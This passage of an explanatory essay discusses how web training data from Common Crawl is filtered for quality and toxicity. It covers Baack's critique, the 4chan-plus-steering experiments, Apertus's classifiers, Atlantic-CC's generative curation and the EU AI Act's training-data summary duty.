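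From this trend they predict that a collection of 240 trillion tokens, covering Common Crawl up to 2023, would beat RefinedWeb once training reaches around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times more than they estimate for the largest training runs, about 5 × 10^26. The prediction is rough because it extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested. For now, a builder with a limited budget has good reason to filter for quality.

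The result does not address Baack's concern about harm. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Mohri and colleagues did not measure what their models would write. A model could become better at predicting C4 and also more likely to produce abuse.

The trend weakens one defence of crude filters. A builder can currently argue that a quality classifier wrongly removes some communities' writing but is necessary for a capable model. If the trend continues, the builders with the most computing power will gradually lose that defence, and they will have to decide what to do with the harmful text that their filters used to remove.

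### Removing harmful text or labelling it

Baack notes that some researchers want to keep toxic text in the training data so that the model becomes better at detecting and avoiding it. If that works better than removing it, he writes, problematic content should be "annotated rather than filtered out".

Labels have the advantage of being easier to reverse than deletions. If a classifier wrongly labels a page as toxic, the next builder can ignore the label and keep the page. Mistakes would be common, however. In the queer slang research, Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 7.8 percent of the harmless sentences, and another classifier flagged 31.2 percent. A builder who deleted everything the second classifier labeled as toxic would still remove harmless text.

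EleutherAI took a similar position when it made the Pile, saying in its paper that it preferred to "document" rather than "eliminate" worrying content. It published figures such as the share of profane words in each part of the dataset, which help a builder choose between parts but not between individual pages. It made exceptions, such as leaving out the US Congressional Record, partly because of the extremely racist material it found there.

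Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether keeping toxic text in training data can help. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then corrected the models by steering, which means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity away from it while the model writes.

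The table gives their results for C4 alone and for the mixture with 10 percent 4chan text. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of what the models wrote from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are standard sets of prompts.

| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
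| C4 | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 and 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| C4 and 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same model was less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone, with almost no increase in loss. Stronger steering lowered its Toxigen score to 2.63 but raised the loss to 3.23.

Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so steering against toxicity disturbs those concepts too. They think more examples give toxicity a clearer direction of its own. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text. The benefit of steering peaked at 10 percent 4chan text and shrank when they added more.

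Other corrections also worked, though not equally well. The model trained with 4chan text scored 27.45 on Toxigen after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, against 38.86 for the model trained without it. The gap was small after ordinary training on example answers, at 37.62 against 39.27.

This is better evidence for keeping toxic text than for labelling it, because the 4chan text carried no labels. The team also tested two earlier methods that label each piece of training text for toxicity and then prompt the model for non-toxic writing. These scored 22.02 and 18.99 on Toxigen, much better than C4 without correction, but made little difference on Real Toxicity Prompts. Unlabelled 4chan text with weak steering beat both methods on both tests. Labels would still tell other builders what a dataset contains, which is a large part of why Baack wants them.

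The models were small, and larger ones might not respond in the same way. Relying on correction is also risky because, if a builder releases a model for download, users who switch off the steering are left with a model more toxic than one trained on C4 alone. Removal may therefore be better for material such as the hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, where the aim is for the model not to have the knowledge at all. Baack's alternative is better suited to a chatbot that has to recognise insults.

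## Who should answer for curation, and how outsiders could check it

The work of removing or labeling toxic text continues after a release, because words change meaning and new kinds of junk appear on the web. In his FAccT paper, Baack divides this work between AI builders and Common Crawl.

### What Baack asks of each side

Baack wants AI builders to filter for more than pornography and to document their methods consistently so that others can compare filtered versions before choosing one. He also wants them to stop defaulting to C4 and Pile-CC, to support organisations that would filter Common Crawl for everyone, and to agree on industry standards for models in consumer products. These standards could combine automatic detection with human moderators who work under fair conditions.

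When a filter misses harmful text, AI builders try to contain its effects after pre-training. Baack points out that the data workers who moderate for them often have precarious jobs. Weak filtering therefore shifts some of the burden from builders to those workers.

Baack asks Common Crawl to state the biases of its crawls prominently, publish measurements of toxicity, explain its decisions and give outsiders a formal way to request changes. It could also rewrite its terms of use so that anyone who trains a language model on its data must credit Common Crawl, or even disclose how they filtered the data. His most ambitious suggestion is to let the public help choose pages, since a ranking based on links tends to miss communities with little presence online.

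None of this requires Common Crawl to delete hate speech. It could publish a toxicity score for each page and keep the page in its data, which would help researchers who measure hate speech as much as builders who want to avoid it. The director's view that people who use the data should do the removing is a good answer to a demand for deletion, but Baack mostly asks for information.

### Common Crawl's share

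Common Crawl now presents itself as central to AI, so its founding purpose doesn't settle what responsibilities it has. In a UK submission, it estimated that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of training tokens, so it can hardly treat AI training as a side use.

Common Crawl also has more resources than it did when GPT-3 came out. At that time it had one employee and relied entirely on Elbaz's money, but it has since raised funds and hired staff. Since April 2026, it has offered parts of its archive on Hugging Face, where many builders already look for datasets.

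Builders know things that Common Crawl can't, such as what a model is for and who will use it. A sensible division of responsibility would have Common Crawl describe what it collected and builders decide what suits their model.

Common Crawl handles only part of its share of the responsibility well. Its homepage, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, links to crawl statistics and a list of known errors, and features a staff study of what the crawler keeps and loses. But it also advertises "3–5 billion new pages added each month". The whole November 2026 crawl was smaller than that, and only about a third of its addresses were new.

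Some publishers want their content removed from Common Crawl itself. Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, quoted in *A Profile of Common Crawl*, accused the nonprofit of opening "a back door" to paywalled articles for AI companies and apparently lying to publishers about it. Common Crawl rejected the accusation, saying its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages and does not go behind paywalls.

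An attribution rule would be less drastic than removal, but it might miss the companies that disclose least. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the largest AI companies have "seemingly moved on" to their own crawlers, while open models still rely on Common Crawl. If so, the rule would mostly bind builders who already name their sources. Hall's account also makes the 70 to 90 percent estimate look doubtful for the newest commercial models, though their makers publish too little for anyone to check.

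### Methods and reasons

The record of excluded data that Dodge and colleagues recommended would show outsiders which pages were left out, but not the reasons for excluding them.

Another line of research studies the people behind datasets. Denton and colleagues proposed investigating how and why a dataset was created, and whose values influenced the choice of data. Baack adapted their approach for his study of Common Crawl. Orr and Crawford (2023) interviewed dataset creators and found that much of their work was ad hoc. The creators were under pressure to make datasets large, lacked resources, took shortcuts and were unsure who was accountable.

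Baack didn't interview AI builders, and these interviews partly fill that gap. They suggest that crude filters result at least partly from haste and lack of money rather than indifference. That doesn't excuse a wealthy company, but it means that telling builders to be more careful probably won't be enough.

Baack later helped to turn these concerns into practical advice. In June 2024 Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 researchers and practitioners, and he was one of four project leads for the resulting paper. In it, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, sort datasets into three tiers of openness:

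| Tier | What the makers provide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An account of sources and processing that lets others make a similar dataset | mC4, a multilingual version of C4 |
| 2 | The same account and a free download | The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb |
| 3 | The account, the download and an open licence covering all the contents | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

The tiers measure openness and don't reflect how carefully a dataset was filtered. The Pile is in the second tier despite its Reddit-based quality filter, and a dataset could reach the third tier with a blocklist as crude as C4's.

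The paper therefore also asks makers to explain the reason for every filtering step and to say what they mean by "high-quality data". Makers who employ data workers should describe how they recruited them, what conditions the workers had and what guidelines the workers followed.

A stated reason can still be a poor one. For example, EleutherAI chose Pile-CC's threshold to reach a target size, but Baack could criticise that reason only because EleutherAI had published it.

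### How Apertus measures up

Apertus, a family of open language models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, comes much closer to what Baack wants. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Most of the web text came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl, and from more selective versions of those datasets.

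The team trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish. The training examples came mainly from a dataset of text rated for five kinds of harm: racial or origin bias, gender or sexuality bias, religious bias, ability bias, and violence and abuse. The team counted an example as toxic if any of its ratings was above zero. They then scored the web documents in each language and removed the 5 percent with the highest scores.

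This goes well beyond pornography, and the team published the code and the classifiers. Outsiders can run a classifier on sentences about a particular group and see how it scores them, which they can't do with a private filter.

The fixed 5 percent is harder to defend. It does have a practical advantage. Each classifier learned from equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, so its raw scores probably exaggerate how likely an ordinary web page is to be toxic, and ranking the pages avoids having to interpret those scores. But a fixed share ignores how much toxic text a language actually has. Suppose two languages have 100,000 documents each, and the classifiers rank every toxic document above every harmless one:

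| | Toxic documents | Removed | Toxic documents left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Language B | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

Even perfect classifiers would leave 3,000 toxic documents in one language and discard 4,000 harmless ones in the other. The account of the toxicity filter doesn't explain why the team chose 5 percent. It shows how the scores are distributed in each language, but not how often the classifiers mislabel text about particular groups.

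The filter also covers less of the data than readers might infer from "nine languages." The team trained the models on text in 1,811 languages but applied no quality or toxicity filter outside the 20 with the most data, because the amount of available text drops off quickly after those. This preserves scarce text in smaller languages, along with any abuse it contains.

The team exempted FineWeb-Edu, a set of pages that another classifier had judged educational, from the English toxicity classifier because it considered that selection a filter already. FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the larger model's training, so the toxicity classifier removed nothing from that text. Choosing educational pages probably excludes a lot of abuse, but it is also a quality filter, with the same risk of narrowing the data as Pile-CC's.

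Apertus also shows that builders can respect publishers' wishes when they filter crawl data. The team checked the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025 and removed sites that had blocked AI crawlers, even from crawls dating back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. The approach required no change to Common Crawl's archive, but it protects publishers only when builders choose to adopt it.

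### Filters that nobody revises

The most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl came from laboratories that wanted to train their own models. Baack argues that this limits the effort they put into filtering, and that they don't revise their filters after publication, even when critics find faults. The standard version of C4, for example, still has the gaps that the 2021 audit found.

Old versions also stay popular because other builders have used them. BigScience, a research workshop that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included filtered Common Crawl text in its training data partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

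Baack proposes filtering intermediaries, organisations whose main job would be to filter Common Crawl continuously, explain their choices and respond to criticism. He wants several rather than one, which makes sense because people in different places disagree about what is offensive.

Baack's description of the problem is less accurate now than it was in 2024. FineWeb came out that year and, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), now includes crawls up to June 2025. NVIDIA has produced a second version of its dataset, Nemotron-CC, and its *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* gives a recipe for making similar data. The four steps are extracting and cleaning text, removing duplicates, classifying quality and generating synthetic text. None separately checks for harmful content, so NVIDIA's updates don't address Baack's main criticism.

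Builders can also add new crawls to a dataset without revising its filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examines Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. The researchers found one such page in FineWeb, whose language filter had given it a score of 0.985 for being English. When they reconstructed FineWeb's filtering, 3.0 percent of the maze pages in Common Crawl's archive passed. One page does no damage, but website owners have begun to produce junk specifically for AI crawlers, and a filter that nobody revises will not keep up.

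Marin, an open model-building project, already does some of an intermediary's work. Its pipeline, which Held (2026) describes in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, starts with 152 open datasets and removes 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates from a total of 25.25 trillion. The source list and code are public. However, most of the text comes from a handful of laboratories, so Marin still has the dependence that worries Baack.

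Marin decides how much of each kind of text to use by running about 1,000 small training experiments and predicting which mixture will do best on benchmarks. Outsiders can follow the whole calculation, but it gives no reason to keep a community's writing unless a benchmark tests whether a model understands that writing.

### Whether Atlantic-CC is an intermediary

A dataset from December 2026 makes the grounds for filtering easier to read. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces the usual rules and classifiers with a language model that follows a written specification of useful training data. The model reads a raw web page and either turns it into training text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Models trained on the result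 were also up to 12.9 percent better at predicting test text.

Running a large model on every web page would be too expensive, so Liang trained a series of three much smaller models to imitate its decisions, then used them to make Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. The code and models are public.

A written specification suits Baack's argument. People who can't read code could object to a sentence in it, and a builder could change that sentence and run the process again. But outsiders would still have to test whether the model followed the specification. The smaller models agree with the large one on 94.6 percent of filtering decisions, so they disagree on 54 million of every billion pages. Many of those pages could involve a single community, as in the blocklist example.

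Atlantic-CC is so far a dataset with tools for reproducing it, rather than an organisation committed to maintaining it. It is only days old, so there is no upkeep to judge yet. Its stated aim is to provide useful training data, which may or may not involve removing abuse. Another group could come much closer to what Baack has in mind by adding rules about harm to the specification and using the released tools to apply them to each new crawl.

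It would also need money. Baack and colleagues note that makers who give datasets away can't rely on ordinary business models. They suggest public funding and ask whether something like Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells services to heavy users of Wikipedia's free content, could bring in income.

Constant updating also makes models harder to compare. EleutherAI's case study in the same paper argues for "default" datasets that builders reuse for years, so that different models learn from the same text. An intermediary could publish dated versions, letting researchers keep using an old one to compare models while builders of new products took the latest. However, harmful pages removed from the latest version would remain online in old copies.

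### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template calls for the names of the main public datasets they used and a general description of how they avoided or removed illegal content.

This covers only a small part of what Baack wants. Some hate speech is illegal in the EU, but much of the abuse he worries about is not. The template also doesn't require companies to justify a quality classifier or report how many harmless pages a blocklist removed. A reader could learn that a company used Common Crawl without learning which communities' writing it had filtered out.

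A count in March 2026 found only four providers that had published a summary. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary in December 2026 is not necessarily a breach.
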